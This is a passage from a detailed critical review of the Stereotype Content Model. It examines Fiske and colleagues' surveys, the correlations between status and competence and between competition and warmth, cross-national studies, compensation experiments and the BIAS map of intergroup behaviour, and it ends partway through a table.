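The two subgroups, poor Black people and Black professionals, also fit the clusters less neatly than some summaries suggest. The closing discussion of the 2002 article calls poor Black people "incompetent but warm", although Study 1 had put them in the cluster that was low on both competence and warmth. Black professionals scored 3.83 for competence in Study 3. Their warmth score of 3.37 was well above those of the other two groups in their cluster, feminists (2.75) and rich people (2.48). The 2009 article describes Black professionals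 as straddling two clusters, one of envied groups and one that includes the middle class.

### Status, competition and the two dimensions

The table below gives the correlations at the group and individual levels. The Study 1 figures come from the article's table because its text mistakenly repeats the status correlations where the competition results should be.

| Sample | Status and competence, group level | Status and competence, individual level | Competition and warmth, group level | Competition and warmth, individual level |
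|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, students | .98 | .83 | −.68 | −.22 |
| Study 1, other adults | .97 | .64 | −.53 | −.11 |
| Study 2 | .98 | .88 | −.64 | −.31 |
| Study 3 | .97 | .87 | −.69 | −.36 |

Status predicted competence very strongly in every sample. Competition predicted low warmth, but the evidence for this is weaker. The group-level correlation that looks strongest, −.69 in Study 3, is based on only six groups and is not statistically significant. With that few groups, a correlation must be stronger than about .81 to be significant at the usual .05 level.

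The individual-level results for competition were weak in Study 1. Neither correlation was significant at the usual 5% level in the 2002 article, although the table in the 2008 review marks both as significant. The students also fell into two groups. For 52 of them, the correlations centred on −.46, much as the theory predicts, but for another 20 they centred on .13, meaning that these students tended to rate competitive groups as slightly warmer. These 20 may be the students whom the researchers suspected of hurrying, which would fit with the stronger correlations in Studies 2 and 3, where each participant had less to do.

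Cuddy and colleagues offer another reason for the modest results. The questions covered competition over resources but not conflicts over values, which may matter more to how people see another group's intentions.

The model also predicts that status will not affect warmth and that competition will not affect competence. In Study 1, however, competition correlated with competence at .33 among students and .55 among other adults. In Study 2, after the researchers removed "competitive" and "independent" from the competence scale, the correlation was −.16 and no longer significant. But status now correlated with warmth at the individual level (.36), slightly more strongly than competition did (−.31). Fiske and colleagues suggest that the in-groups caused this, since they were high in both status and warmth. That may well be right, because the link did not appear in the other samples. If so,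 the pairing of each cause with one dimension depends partly on which groups are on the list.

### Whether status and competence are the same thing

A correlation of .98 is suspiciously high, about what two versions of the same scale would produce. The survey may have measured a single quality, success, under two names.

Fiske and colleagues reply that having a prestigious job is different from being intelligent or skilful. The 2008 review says more explicitly that the status questions are about a group's social position, while the competence questions are about traits. The correlation also stayed at .98 in Study 2, which had no question about education, so the similarity between "well educated" and "intelligent" cannot have produced it.

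The factor analyses also support the researchers' case, because status and competence repeatedly formed separate factors. Respondents could therefore disagree about a group's competence without disagreeing in the same way about its status.

Fiske and her colleagues also deny that the result was obvious, because a resentful culture could have given successful groups no credit for ability. The survey found little sign of that for the groups it covered.

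These replies show that status and competence are distinct ideas, but not that respondents judged them independently. Someone who knows little about a group apart from its jobs and income may infer its competence from those, as the theory says people do. This would produce nearly the same correlation as a single judgement recorded twice. A survey could distinguish the two possibilities only if it included groups with high status and low competence, or the reverse, and with a correlation of .98 there were hardly any.

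### Why averages correlate so strongly

Much of the difference between the group-level and individual-level results comes from averaging, which cancels out most of what is peculiar to each person's ratings and leaves the view respondents share.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how quickly this happens. Its usual purpose, as in the University of Florida's *Formulae for Reliability Studies*, is to estimate how reliable a test would be at a different length. Here each additional rater plays the part of an additional stretch of test:

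Reliability of the average = (n × r) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the formula, r is the reliability of a single rater and n is the number of raters. Suppose r is only .30, meaning that 30% of the variation in one person's ratings reflects the shared view. With the 73 students in Study 1, the numerator is 73 × .30 = 21.9 and the denominator is 1 + 72 × .30 = 22.6, so the reliability of the average is about .97. With the 38 raters in the other sample, it is .94.

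The calculation treats raters as interchangeable, although real people are not. According to the reference entry *Spearman-Brown formula*, the same kind of assumption is almost certainly false for tests of different lengths, but the predictions are still a sensible guide.

Random error makes measures less reliable and weakens the correlations between them. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the expected correlation is the correlation between the shared views multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the shared views of competition and warmth correlated at −.70, and a single rater's reliability were .30 for both, one person's answers would show a correlation of about −.21, while the averages of 73 people would show about −.68. The students' actual results were −.22 and −.68. The example uses invented numbers that happen to fit this sample, but it shows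 that the same answers can produce a weak correlation for individuals and a strong one for the averages.

However, the individual results can reflect considered disagreement as well as noise, and the formula counts every departure from the shared view as error. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, call the underlying difficulty the "group-to-person generalizability problem". One of their examples is a crowd whose average guess of an ox's weight is said to have been perfect, although that average represented only one person in the crowd.

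People seem to disagree more about warmth than about status. In *Groups' warmth is a personal matter* (2020), Koch, Imhoff and colleagues had 201 Americans each rate 42 groups twice on a single dimension. Differences between groups that raters agreed on explained 55% of the variation in ratings of agency, which covers power, wealth and status, but only 16% for warmth. Personal disagreements about particular groups explained 28% of the variation for agency and 47% for warmth.

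These raters gave their own views, so the figures may overstate disagreement about what society thinks. Still, they suggest one reason competition predicted warmth so poorly within individuals. If 16% is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .93 for the average of 73 raters, so a map of group averages would look precise even though people disagreed widely about which groups were warm.

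### Pity, envy, contempt and admiration

In Study 4, a new sample of students rated how much each group from Study 2 made people feel each of 24 emotions. The researchers combined 17 of these emotions into four scales. The envy scale combined envy and jealousy, and the pity scale combined pity and sympathy. The admiration scale combined admiration with pride, fondness, respect and inspiration. The contempt scale was the broadest, with eight emotions, including anger, disgust, hatred, shame and unease.

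The clusters came from Study 2, so different people supplied the trait ratings and the emotion ratings. This makes the test more convincing, because nobody could adjust their emotion ratings to fit trait ratings they had just given. The highest-rated emotion for each cluster is in bold.

| Cluster from Study 2 | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | **2.72** | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
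| More competent than warm | **2.82** | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| More warm than competent | 2.29 | 1.03 | **3.66** | 1.70 |
| Low on both | 1.36 | 1.03 | **3.39** | 2.50 |
| Middle | **2.06** | 1.26 | 1.96 | 1.82 |

The theory's predictions mostly held when each emotion was compared across clusters. Envy was much higher for the competent but less warm groups than for any other cluster. Pity was highest for older and disabled people, and contempt for the poor. Fiske and colleagues count 20 predictions, one for each emotion in each cluster, and report that 19 held. That count overstates the support for the theory, because 15 of the 20 predicted only that an emotion would be low.

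Comparing the emotions within each row gives a less orderly result. Poor people, welfare recipients and homeless people were expected to draw contempt, but they drew considerably more pity (3.39) than contempt (2.50). The formal test missed this because it compared contempt with the average of the other three emotions. That average was only 1.93, since hardly anybody envied or admired these groups. The authors call the pity "not surprising, in hindsight".

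Under the theory, respondents who blame poverty on society should feel pity and those who blame the poor themselves should feel contempt, which could explain why groups rated low in both warmth and competence drew pity as well as contempt. People might also blame welfare recipients more than homeless people, but the article reports only averages for the whole cluster of three groups. Compared with older and disabled people, the poor received less admiration and more contempt, and these differences were larger than the difference in pity.

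The "envied" groups also drew slightly more admiration than envy (2.82 against 2.58), and slightly more admiration than the in-groups did. This result is less damaging, because the researchers expected some grudging admiration for successful groups and regard it as part of envy, a mixed emotion. They warn that this mixture could turn hostile when people feel threatened. But the ratings do not show that the admiration was grudging. The cluster included professionals and educated people, whom university students might admire without reservation.

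Respondents reported mostly mild emotions toward the groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, only pity rose above the midpoint in any cluster, though envy and contempt still distinguished some groups from others.

### Cause, private belief and "cold" groups

The researchers acknowledge that the survey cannot show that status causes a reputation for competence, or that competition causes a reputation for coldness. Respondents may instead assume that a group is competitive because they have heard it is cold. Later experiments addressed this problem by changing a group's status or competitiveness and measuring the effect on its image.

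The ratings also do not show what the respondents themselves believed, since the questions were about society's views. But the few differences between respondents suggest that their own social position sometimes affected their answers. In 10 of the 280 comparisons by gender and ethnicity, White men tended to give more negative ratings than White women and members of minorities. In another seven, members of minorities saw low-status groups as less competitive than White respondents did.

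The word "cold" needs the most care, because the groups given that label in Study 2 averaged 3.23 for warmth, which is above the midpoint of the scale. This was no lower than the 3.14 of the middle cluster, which was not labelled cold. The students in Study 1 also rated the two clusters almost the same for warmth, at 3.12 for the "cold" one and 3.14 for the middle one. The same problem can arise with competence. Housewives, one of the model's examples of an incompetent group, scored 3.06 for competence in Study 3.

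Fiske and colleagues point out that the competent cluster was significantly less warm than the warm clusters in all nine tests. Cuddy and colleagues later made this comparison part of the definition, counting a cluster as low in warmth if it scores lower for warmth than the high-warmth clusters. The results are good evidence that Americans think society sees Asians, Jews and professionals as less warm than older people or the middle class, but not that they think society sees these groups as cold. Rich people and feminists come closer to being seen as cold, with warmth scores of 2.48 and 2.75 in Study 3.

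## Surveys in other countries

All the respondents in the 2002 survey were Americans rating American groups, so its results might partly reflect American culture. *Stereotype content model across cultures* (Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways this could happen. Norms against open prejudice could lead Americans to balance an insult with a compliment, which would make stereotypes look mixed. Americans also believe unusually strongly that people get what they deserve, which could explain why they see successful groups as competent.

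Later surveys found the link between status and competence in every country they covered. The link between competition and low warmth appeared much less consistently, and the proportion of mixed stereotypes varied widely between countries.

### How researchers carry the survey abroad

The procedure follows Study 2 of the 2002 survey. Local people, usually students, name the groups. Translators put the questions into the local language, and someone else translates them back into English as a check. A second set of respondents then rates how their society sees the groups, and the researchers compute new averages, clusters and correlations.

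In this design, participants rate local groups on traits chosen elsewhere. The design can therefore test the model's claims about the two dimensions, mixed stereotypes, status and competition, but most of these surveys leave out emotions. They also cannot show whether people in another country would think of warmth and competence without being asked about them.

### How Europeans see one another

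Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,028 people, nearly all of them students, in seven European and three East Asian societies. First, 40 Belgian students rated the American list of groups. The pattern held, with 74% of the groups showing a significant difference between their warmth and competence ratings.

In another survey, 755 respondents in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain rated the 15 countries then in the European Union. Because the list of member states was fixed, the researchers could not pick groups to suit the theory. Respondents rated Germany and Britain as the most competent countries (4.01 out of 5) and the least warm (2.73). Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a cluster that was warmer (3.53) and less competent (3.13), and the other eight countries fell between the two. No country scored high on both dimensions or low on both.

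Status predicted competence in all seven samples. Competition was almost uncorrelated with warmth in France, the Netherlands and Britain (between −.02 and −.05). The researchers suggest that questions about competing for limited resources made little sense for fellow members of the EU. The competition scale was least reliable in these three samples, which gives this explanation some support.

Respondents also rated their own countries, and mostly agreed with outsiders about whether the country was stronger in warmth or competence. Portuguese and Spanish students rated their nations as more warm than competent, while German, British and Dutch students did the reverse.

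*Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries* (Gligorić, Jost and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division on a world scale in a much larger survey. It asked 12,339 people for their own views of Western Europeans, Western Africans and their fellow nationals. "Non-Western" here includes Eastern Europe. On average, people rated Western Europeans as more competent but less warm than their own nation, and Western Africans as less competent and about equally warm. The gaps between Western Europeans and people's own nation, in both competence and warmth, were wider in poorer countries and in those that lose most from unequal trade.

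These results fit the model's claim about status, and they reflect participants' own opinions rather than their guesses about what society thinks. However, the stereotypes did not carry over to a second task, in which participants read about a restaurant worker who had been unjustly injured. The worker's nationality did not affect how unjust they thought the injury was or how much compensation they proposed.

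### In-groups in East Asia

In the last part of the 2009 study, students in Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea rated groups that other local students had listed, such as Filipino maids in Hong Kong and "full-fledged members of society" in Japan. The correlations below are at the individual level.

| Sample | Students | Groups | Groups with a significant gap between warmth and competence | Status and competence | Competition and warmth |
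|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 60 | 27 | 59% | .87 | −.15 |
| Japan | 82 | 21 | 86% | .75 | −.17 |
| South Korea | 91 | 23 | 78% | .64 | −.39 |

Cuddy and colleagues report that every sample had both kinds of mixed cluster. By their own definition, the South Korean sample had only one, because its "warm but incompetent" cluster did not score significantly higher for warmth (3.20) than for competence (2.98). As in the American survey, the researchers left out some extreme cases. From the Japanese list, they excluded offenders, politicians, political parties and a minority group, three of them because their warmth scores were so low.

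None of the three samples had a cluster of groups high in both warmth and competence. In the American survey, respondents placed reference groups there, meaning their own groups and those that society treats as its standard. Japanese students placed their own university among the competent but less warm groups, and their families and friends among the warm but less competent ones. Hong Kong students placed students in the middle.

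The researchers attribute this to collectivism, a cultural emphasis on relationships and harmony over individual independence, which encourages people to be modest about their own groups. They compared ratings of students, an in-group for these samples, with the average for all other groups. Positive numbers mean students scored higher.

| Sample | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | −.06 | .39 |
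| Japan | .10 | −.07 |
| South Korea | .19 | .17 |
| Belgium | .36 | .51 |
| United States (2002, Study 2) | .39 | .17 |

This comparison is better evidence of East Asian modesty than the missing cluster, because most of the American samples in 2002 also lacked that cluster, as did the Europeans who rated EU countries. The researchers explain the European result separately, by suggesting that EU citizens avoid placing one member above the rest, and they admit that needing two explanations seems unparsimonious. In the table, Hong Kong students still gave their own group a clear advantage in warmth. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from three student samples.

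According to an older theory, which Cuddy and colleagues trace to William Graham Sumner and Gordon Allport, people look down on out-groups because they first favour their own. The East Asian students reported that their societies look down on several groups, such as the unemployed in Hong Kong, but they didn't report that any group is admired in every respect. Contempt for some groups therefore doesn't seem to require an idealised in-group, at least in shared stereotypes.

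### Income inequality and mixed stereotypes

*Nations' income inequality predicts ambivalence in stereotype content* (Durante, Fiske and colleagues, 2013) combined 37 samples from 25 countries and territories to study why stereotypes are more mixed in some places than in others. The main surveys had 3,229 respondents, most of them students.

Researchers measured how mixed a society's stereotypes were by correlating warmth with competence across all the groups in a sample. A lower correlation means more mixed stereotypes, which rate a group high on one dimension and low on the other. If a society sees every group as either both warm and competent or neither, the correlation is close to 1. If groups fill all four corners of the map equally, half of them are mixed and the correlation is 0. If every group is mixed, it is close to −1.

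The correlations between warmth and competence averaged .40 and ranged from −.19 in Mexico to .91 among Protestants in Northern Ireland. The two American samples had some of the lowest correlations, at −.09 and −.03, so stereotypes in the United States, where the theory began, are unusually mixed.

Durante and colleagues compared these figures with the Gini index, which measures income inequality from 0, where every family has the same income, to 100, where one family has all of it. The correlation was −.34, so more unequal countries tended to have more mixed stereotypes. Inequality accounted for about 12% of the variation between samples.

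The proposed reason is that mixed stereotypes make inequality easier to accept. If poor people are thought to be warm and rich people cold, every class seems to have some advantage, and people have less reason to object. Durante and colleagues cite an experiment in which women became less willing to take collective action after reading benevolent sexist statements, and more willing after reading hostile ones. In the survey, the correlation between warmth and competence was also lower where more groups were seen as warm but incompetent, but it was unrelated to the number of groups seen as competent but cold. This fits the idea that mixed stereotypes console the disadvantaged, though it doesn't show that they keep anyone from protesting.

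The link is fragile. Several countries supplied more than one of the 37 samples, but each country has a single Gini score, so the samples are not independent tests. Inequality also cannot explain differences within a country, such as the range of correlations from .28 to .80 across the four Swiss samples, or the gap in Israel between .08 among Jews and .81 among Arabs. Averaging the published figures within each of the 25 places leaves the link about as strong, at −.35, but no longer statistically significant. It also just missed significance when Durante and colleagues controlled for average income (p = .08), and again when they corrected for unreliable scales (p = .09).

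The same data gave a broader test of the model's claims about social position. At the group level, correlations between status and competence ranged from .74 to .99 across all 36 samples that included both measures, but competition significantly predicted low warmth in only 15. Among the East Asian samples, only South Korea's group-level result for competition and warmth was significant, and Israeli Arabs saw competitive groups as warmer.

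Inequality may be part of the reason. Competitive groups had colder reputations in more equal countries, and this pattern was more strongly linked to the Gini index (.48) than mixed stereotypes were. Durante and colleagues suggest that people in unequal societies accept competition as a normal way to get ahead, while people in more equal ones see it as unnecessary and selfish.

### Peace and conflict

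Fiske recounts in the Association for Psychological Science's *War and Peace and Stereotypes* that two groups fitted the inequality explanation especially badly: Israeli Arabs and people in Northern Ireland had much less mixed stereotypes than their countries' inequality would suggest. Both lived in places with a history of conflict, so the team looked at conflict next.

Durante, Fiske and colleagues (2017), in *Ambivalent stereotypes link to peace, conflict, and inequality across 38 nations*, compared stereotypes in 49 samples (4,344 respondents) with countries' scores on the Global Peace Index, a published measure of conflict. Stereotypes were least mixed in very peaceful countries, such as Denmark, and in countries with a lot of conflict, such as Pakistan. They were most mixed in countries between these extremes, such as the United States. *Stereotyping Immigrants* (Fiske, 2017) reports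 that the curved part of this relationship was significant (p = .012) but the straight-line part was not (p = .11).

The researchers propose a different reason for each end of the curve. People in a conflict need to tell friends from enemies, so they want clear images of groups. In a very peaceful country, most groups share the national identity and only a few are outcasts. Countries in the middle have more complicated relations between groups, and mixed stereotypes may help to justify them.

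This account is plausible but hard to test with the same kind of data. The idea came from exceptions in the earlier study, and Fiske's chart of the new data includes many of the same samples. The 2017 paper also reports that the inequality link held again, but the overlap makes this only a partial replication.

*Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* reports a moderate positive correlation between warmth and competence, and attributes it to Russia's high level of conflict. Because the theory's curve has two explanations, a similar correlation in a peaceful country would have fitted it equally well.

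*Friend or foe?* (Princeton University, 2017) acknowledges that surveys that follow the same countries over time would be more informative. If stereotypes became more mixed after inequality rose, for example, that would be better evidence than a comparison of countries that also differ in history, religion and ethnic make-up.

### A large survey in China

Most of these national samples were small. For *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* (2021), Ji, Yang and colleagues collected usable ratings of 41 groups from 1,315 undergraduates in 2018, with each student rating only four or five groups. Another 268 students rated status and competition, so no student could adjust one set of answers to match the other.

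| Cluster | Examples | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | Soldiers, firefighters, professors, scientists, undergraduates | 3.76 | 3.66 |
| More competent than warm | Rich people, businesspeople, government officials, film and television stars, "strong women" | 3.61 | 3.08 |
| More warm than competent | Older people, farmers, housewives, migrant workers, disabled people, poor people | 3.18 | 3.47 |
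| Low on both | Criminals, terrorists, drug addicts, beggars, unemployed people, urban management officers | 2.75 | 2.43 |

Much of this resembles the American results. Urban management officers, who police street vendors, are a local case. Ji and colleagues connect their poor reputation with news reports of violent clashes. Undergraduates rated their own group highly on both dimensions, unlike the Hong Kong students in 2009. The researchers suggest growing individualism among young Chinese people as an explanation, but the two surveys were also done in different places and included different groups.

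Both predictions about social position held. Status correlated with competence at .81, a little below the average of .90 in the 2013 study. Competition correlated with warmth at −.77, a much stronger link than in most countries. This may be partly because the competition scale included a question about whether a group's values clash with those of most Chinese people, which supports the earlier suggestion that conflicts over values matter for warmth. But the list of groups also included terrorists and criminals, whose values most people would reject for the same reasons they consider these groups cold.

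Whether Chinese stereotypes are mostly mixed depends on the measure. Warmth and competence ratings differed significantly for 35 of the 41 groups, and 24 groups (59%) belonged to a mixed cluster. That share is close to the 61% average for the samples that Durante and colleagues counted as having highly mixed stereotypes. But warmth and competence correlated at .585, which by their index means that stereotypes are not very mixed. Ji and colleagues note that, under the theory about conflict, this correlation could mean that China had become either more or less peaceful.

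Two earlier Chinese studies had found correlations of only .12 and .18, but the difference need not reflect a change in Chinese society, because the correlation depends on which groups are on the list. Leaving out one group, drug addicts, and recalculating from the published averages lowers it from .59 to .48.

The cluster labels can mislead here too. Students rated farmers (3.44) and migrant workers (3.43) as more competent than government workers (3.31), although only government workers belong to a "competent" cluster. An earlier survey of 4,659 Chinese adults classed doctors as warm but low in competence because they scored lower than other groups in the survey, but Ji and colleagues point out that every group had scored high on both dimensions.

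### What "universal" can mean

Cuddy and colleagues call the model's principles potentially universal. This could mean that groups have the same reputations everywhere, that the same social conditions produce those reputations, or that people everywhere judge groups by warmth and competence.

Only a few groups have similar reputations across countries. In the 2013 study, rich people were consistently seen as competent but cold, older and disabled people as warm but incompetent, and immigrants and unemployed people as low on both. Most groups could not be compared, because 140 of the 235 that people named appeared on only one list. Views of the same group can also differ between places. Belgian students rating the American list saw welfare recipients as warm, and poor people were in the warm cluster in mainland China but low on both dimensions in Hong Kong. The model allows for such differences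 because a group's status and competitiveness can vary between societies.

The evidence that stereotypes have the same causes everywhere is strong for status and weak for competition. Status predicted competence in rich and poor countries, both when people rated nations and when they rated social groups within one country. But the ratings of status and competence are so similar that it is hard to show from the international surveys, as from the American one, that people judge the two separately. Competition predicted low warmth only in some places, so a universal claim about competition would have to specify when it makes a group seem cold.

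People in every country surveyed could rate groups on warmth and competence, but using two dimensions instead of one was more useful in some places than in others. Among Protestants in Northern Ireland, the two ratings were so similar that a single scale from bad to good would have captured most of the differences between groups. Cuddy and colleagues accept that there may be other dimensions, and that warmth and competence may mean somewhat different things in different cultures. In a doctoral dissertation on how psychologists measure stereotype content, Friehs lists universality among the model's assumptions that have not been examined enough. The surveys support a more modest conclusion, that warmth and competence are usually informative about a group's reputation, though they may not be the first things people everywhere want to know.

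## Experiments on causes, emotions and behaviour

Surveys in many countries have found that people see high-status groups as competent, but surveys cannot show that status causes this perception. An experiment can test this by describing the same group as successful to some people, chosen at random, and as unsuccessful to others. If the first set rate the group as more competent, the description is the likely reason. Such experiments support both of the causes in the Stereotype Content Model, status and competition. Other experiments have found that a group's image also depends on which group people compare it with. Experiments have also tested the model's later claims about how people treat each kind of group.

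### An invented immigrant group

Caprariello, Cuddy and Fiske (2009), in *Social Structure Shapes Cultural Stereotypes and Emotions*, asked 120 undergraduates to read about an unfamiliar ethnic group that would soon be immigrating. Some read that its members typically had prestigious jobs and were well educated and economically successful, while others read that they had low-status jobs and were uneducated and unsuccessful. The descriptions also varied in whether the members took power and resources from other groups in their home country or shared them. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions, then estimated how "people here" would see the newcomers and feel about them.

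Higher status made the group seem more competent, and competition made it seem less warm. Status did not affect perceived warmth, nor did competition affect perceived competence. The two causes were harder to separate in the 2002 survey, where competition was sometimes related to competence and status to warmth. Cuddy and colleagues' 2008 review summarises these results without giving effect sizes. If each version went to the same number of students, every comparison was between about 60 students and another 60, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation, so status could still have had a modest effect on warmth.

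The experiment also tested the emotions that the model links to each social position. As predicted, students expected people to admire successful, cooperative newcomers most, to envy successful, competitive ones most, and to pity unsuccessful, cooperative ones most. Under the model, unsuccessful, competitive newcomers should have drawn the most contempt, but students expected them to draw less than either successful, competitive newcomers or unsuccessful, cooperative ones.

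Cuddy and colleagues suggest that students were reluctant to report such a strong negative feeling towards anybody. That is possible, although the students were predicting other people's feelings, which should have made it easier to be frank. Another possible explanation is that contempt requires blame, and the description gave students no reason to blame these newcomers for being poor.

A more general difficulty is that the descriptions were close in meaning to the traits the students rated. Someone who reads that a group is well educated has already learned something about its abilities, and taking resources from others already sounds unfriendly. The experiment shows that people draw these inferences about a group they know nothing else about. It doesn't show that real groups acquired their reputations this way, or that people never infer high status from a reputation for competence.

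Experiments with pairs of students avoid some of these problems, because the participants judged someone they believed they were interacting with. Russell and Fiske, whose work Cuddy and colleagues describe, had students play a game for cash that they presented either as a "Team Game" or as "Winner Takes All". Students rated their partner as warmer in the team version, both before and after playing, although the partner's moves came from a computer that responded in kind to the student's moves. In a second experiment, two real students competed or cooperated in a trivia challenge, and the researchers shuffled cards to decide which was the "boss" and which the "subordinate". Students rated bosses as more competent even though the ranking was plainly arbitrary. They denied that the set-up had influenced them and attributed their ratings to the partner's character.

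Oldmeadow and Fiske tested the same inference with photographs of houses. People judged the occupants of more expensive houses to be more competent, and the link was stronger among those who thought that some groups will, or should, dominate others. This fits the model, in which seeing successful people as competent helps to justify their position.

### Status or jobs

Alice Eagly's social role theory explains the origin of stereotypes differently. According to the theory, people notice which jobs and other roles the members of a group usually hold, infer traits from what those roles involve, and apply those traits to the whole group. For example, if people often see women looking after children, they conclude that women are caring. Koenig and Eagly's 2014 paper, *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, extended the theory from gender to social groups in general.

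They object that status and competition are hard to observe. Judging them takes some knowledge of how groups in a society are related, yet even young children learn stereotypes. Watching what people do all day, in person or on television, requires much less knowledge.

To test the theory, Koenig and Eagly first asked 313 members of the public and 257 students to name three occupations in which a given group is unusually common. The public named business professional, lawyer and politician for White men, and dry-cleaning worker, doctor and small business owner for Asians. Different participants then rated the groups and the occupations separately. The stereotype of each group closely matched the traits people associated with its typical jobs, for both warmth (which Koenig and Eagly call communion) and competence.

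This result would mean little if people had guessed a group's jobs from its stereotype, so Koenig and Eagly compared the answers with US employment statistics and found them generally accurate. However, the statistics identified only half of the groups and did not cover every occupation. They left out drug dealers, for example, an occupation that participants had named as typical of Black men and that could have come from a stereotype rather than from observation.

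The two theories often make the same predictions, because prestigious jobs are both a sign of status and a kind of role. The "boss" in the trivia game had both. To separate the theories, a researcher would need cases like these:

| Invented comparison | Stereotype Content Model | Social role theory |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups have equal status and neither competes, but one mostly cares for patients and the other mostly packs boxes | Equally warm | The carers seem warmer |
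| Two groups do the same jobs, but people see only one as taking resources from others | The competing group seems colder | Little difference, unless people see the competition in the group's behaviour |

Existing evidence favours each theory in one of these cases. In a 1990 experiment by Hoffman and Hurst, people read about fictional groups of "city workers" and "child raisers" and gave them stereotypes resembling those of men and women. Koenig and Eagly found that when they described a group as taking on different roles in the future, people's predictions of its stereotype depended more on the new roles than on its present image. But new jobs usually change a group's status too, so a change in perceived competence would fit both theories. A change in perceived warmth would better distinguish them, if the new jobs did not also change how competitive the group seemed.

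Caprariello and colleagues, however, changed how warm people thought a group was by describing it as competitive, without mentioning a caring or uncaring occupation. Social role theory, which starts from jobs, also has difficulty explaining the stereotype of feminists. In the 2002 survey they were clearly seen as competent but not warm, yet Koenig and Eagly's participants could not agree on typical occupations for them, or for Muslims, atheists and vegetarians. People may know these groups mainly through political disputes, where competition or a conflict of values is easier to see than work. Cuddy and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible, with social role theory giving a more detailed account of particular roles. That seems right for status, since jobs are one of the main ways people recognise it, but the evidence does not show that either theory can replace the other's account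 of warmth.

### When people compare two groups

In the immigration experiment, each student judged a single group. When people judge two groups together and see one as more competent, they tend to see the other as warmer. Psychologists call this the compensation effect. Its opposite is the halo effect, in which a good opinion on one dimension improves the opinion on the other.

Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, started from a contrast between individuals and groups. People who think somebody is competent often think that person is warm too, while in stereotypes of groups the two are often opposed. Yzerbyt (2018), in *The Dimensional Compensation Model*, describes how the team tested this with two invented groups, Blue and Green. Participants read 16 behaviours for each group, which included:

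- eight about competence, of which six were positive for one group and six were negative for the other;
- four about warmth, two positive and two negative for each group;
- four that concerned neither.

The evidence showed the groups as equally warm, but participants rated the more competent group as less warm. When the researchers varied warmth and held competence equal, participants rated the warmer group as less competent. The larger the difference participants saw on the dimension that varied, the larger the opposite difference they added on the other.

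The compensation effect disappeared when participants learned about only one group. They then rated a highly competent group as slightly warmer than an incompetent one, a weak halo effect. *Compensation between warmth and competence* (Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd, 2010) reports that compensation is specific to warmth and competence. *When compensation guides inferences* (2011), by the same researchers, found it in indirect and implicit measures as well as in direct ratings, so it is more than a habit of balancing answers on a questionnaire.

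Compensation can change the image of a real group within minutes. Participants who rated only Canada saw it as moderately warm and moderately competent. Others saw Canada as more competent than warm if they had just rated Brazil, and as more warm than competent if they had just rated Japan. Belgians' ratings of their own country shifted in the same way after they rated Germany or Italy.

Yzerbyt and his colleagues have also studied when people stop compensating. Psychology students compared themselves with students of other subjects, from medicine, which they saw as much higher in status, to auxiliary nursing, which they saw as much lower. They usually rated the other group higher on one dimension and their own group higher on the second. But when they heard that the other department might take over their building, they favoured their own group on both. Cambon and Yzerbyt, in *Compensation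 is for real*, found a similar limit among people at different levels of real organisations. People compensated when the difference in status was large, which also made the difference seem more legitimate, and they favoured their own group more as it shrank.

High-status and low-status groups seem to compensate for different reasons. Members of high-status groups gave up their claim to warmth more readily when the researchers reminded them of norms against discrimination. Members of low-status groups claimed warmth to protect their self-esteem, and stopped when the researchers gave them another way to feel good about themselves.

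These experiments strengthen the claim that mixed stereotypes are common by showing one way people produce them. They complicate the model's account of warmth, because Blue or Green was judged less warm without competing with anybody. They also support part of Durante and colleagues' explanation for differences between countries, since open conflict made judgements less mixed in the laboratory, as it appeared to do in the surveys.

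Compensation concerns the difference between two groups, though, and the less warm of the two may still seem warm. It also cannot determine every judgement in a long survey. In the international surveys, warmth and competence were positively correlated on average, but the correlation would have been negative if people had always compensated. The experiments best explain why people give mixed descriptions of two groups they often compare, such as the French and the Belgians. Both nationalities rated the French as more competent and the Belgians as warmer.

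### The BIAS map

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map*, extended the model from beliefs and emotions to behaviour. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". They classified behaviour by whether it helps or harms a group and whether it is active or passive. Active behaviour is deliberate and aimed at the group, such as assisting or attacking its members. Passive behaviour takes less effort or intention but still has consequences. It can harm a group through neglect or exclusion. It can also help through what the researchers call passive facilitation, which means going along with a group for convenience, as when people shop at a business whose owners they dislike.

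In the BIAS map, warmth determines active behaviour and competence determines passive behaviour. The reasoning is that other people's intentions call for a quick response, so people help those who seem well-meaning and attack those who seem hostile. Competence is less urgent, but competent people tend to control things that others want, so they are worth associating with, while people who seem to have nothing to offer are easy to ignore.

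| Stereotype | Emotion | Active behaviour | Passive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | Help | Association |
| Warm but incompetent | Pity | Help | Neglect |
| Competent but cold | Envy | Harm | Association |
| Cold and incompetent | Contempt | Harm | Neglect |

The middle two rows contain the most distinctive predictions, because they combine help with harm. Families and institutions may fuss over older people and also neglect them. Customers may use the shops of a successful minority for years and then loot them when order breaks down. Cuddy and colleagues say this happened to Koreans in Los Angeles and Chinese people in Indonesia.

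The main evidence is a telephone survey of 571 American adults, weighted to match the national population. The researchers chose 20 groups, five for each row of the table, and each respondent rated one group from each row. Respondents reported how Americans see these groups, feel about them and treat them. The next table gives the correlations the theory predicted, at the group level and, in brackets, at the individual level.

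| Behaviour | Stereotype | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Active help | Warmth .73 (.47) | Admiration .59 (.49), pity .51 (.40) |
| Active harm | Warmth −.55 (−.34) | Contempt .93 (.54), envy .22 (.21) |
| Passive help | Competence .77 (.64) | Admiration .95 (.74), envy .57 (.43) |
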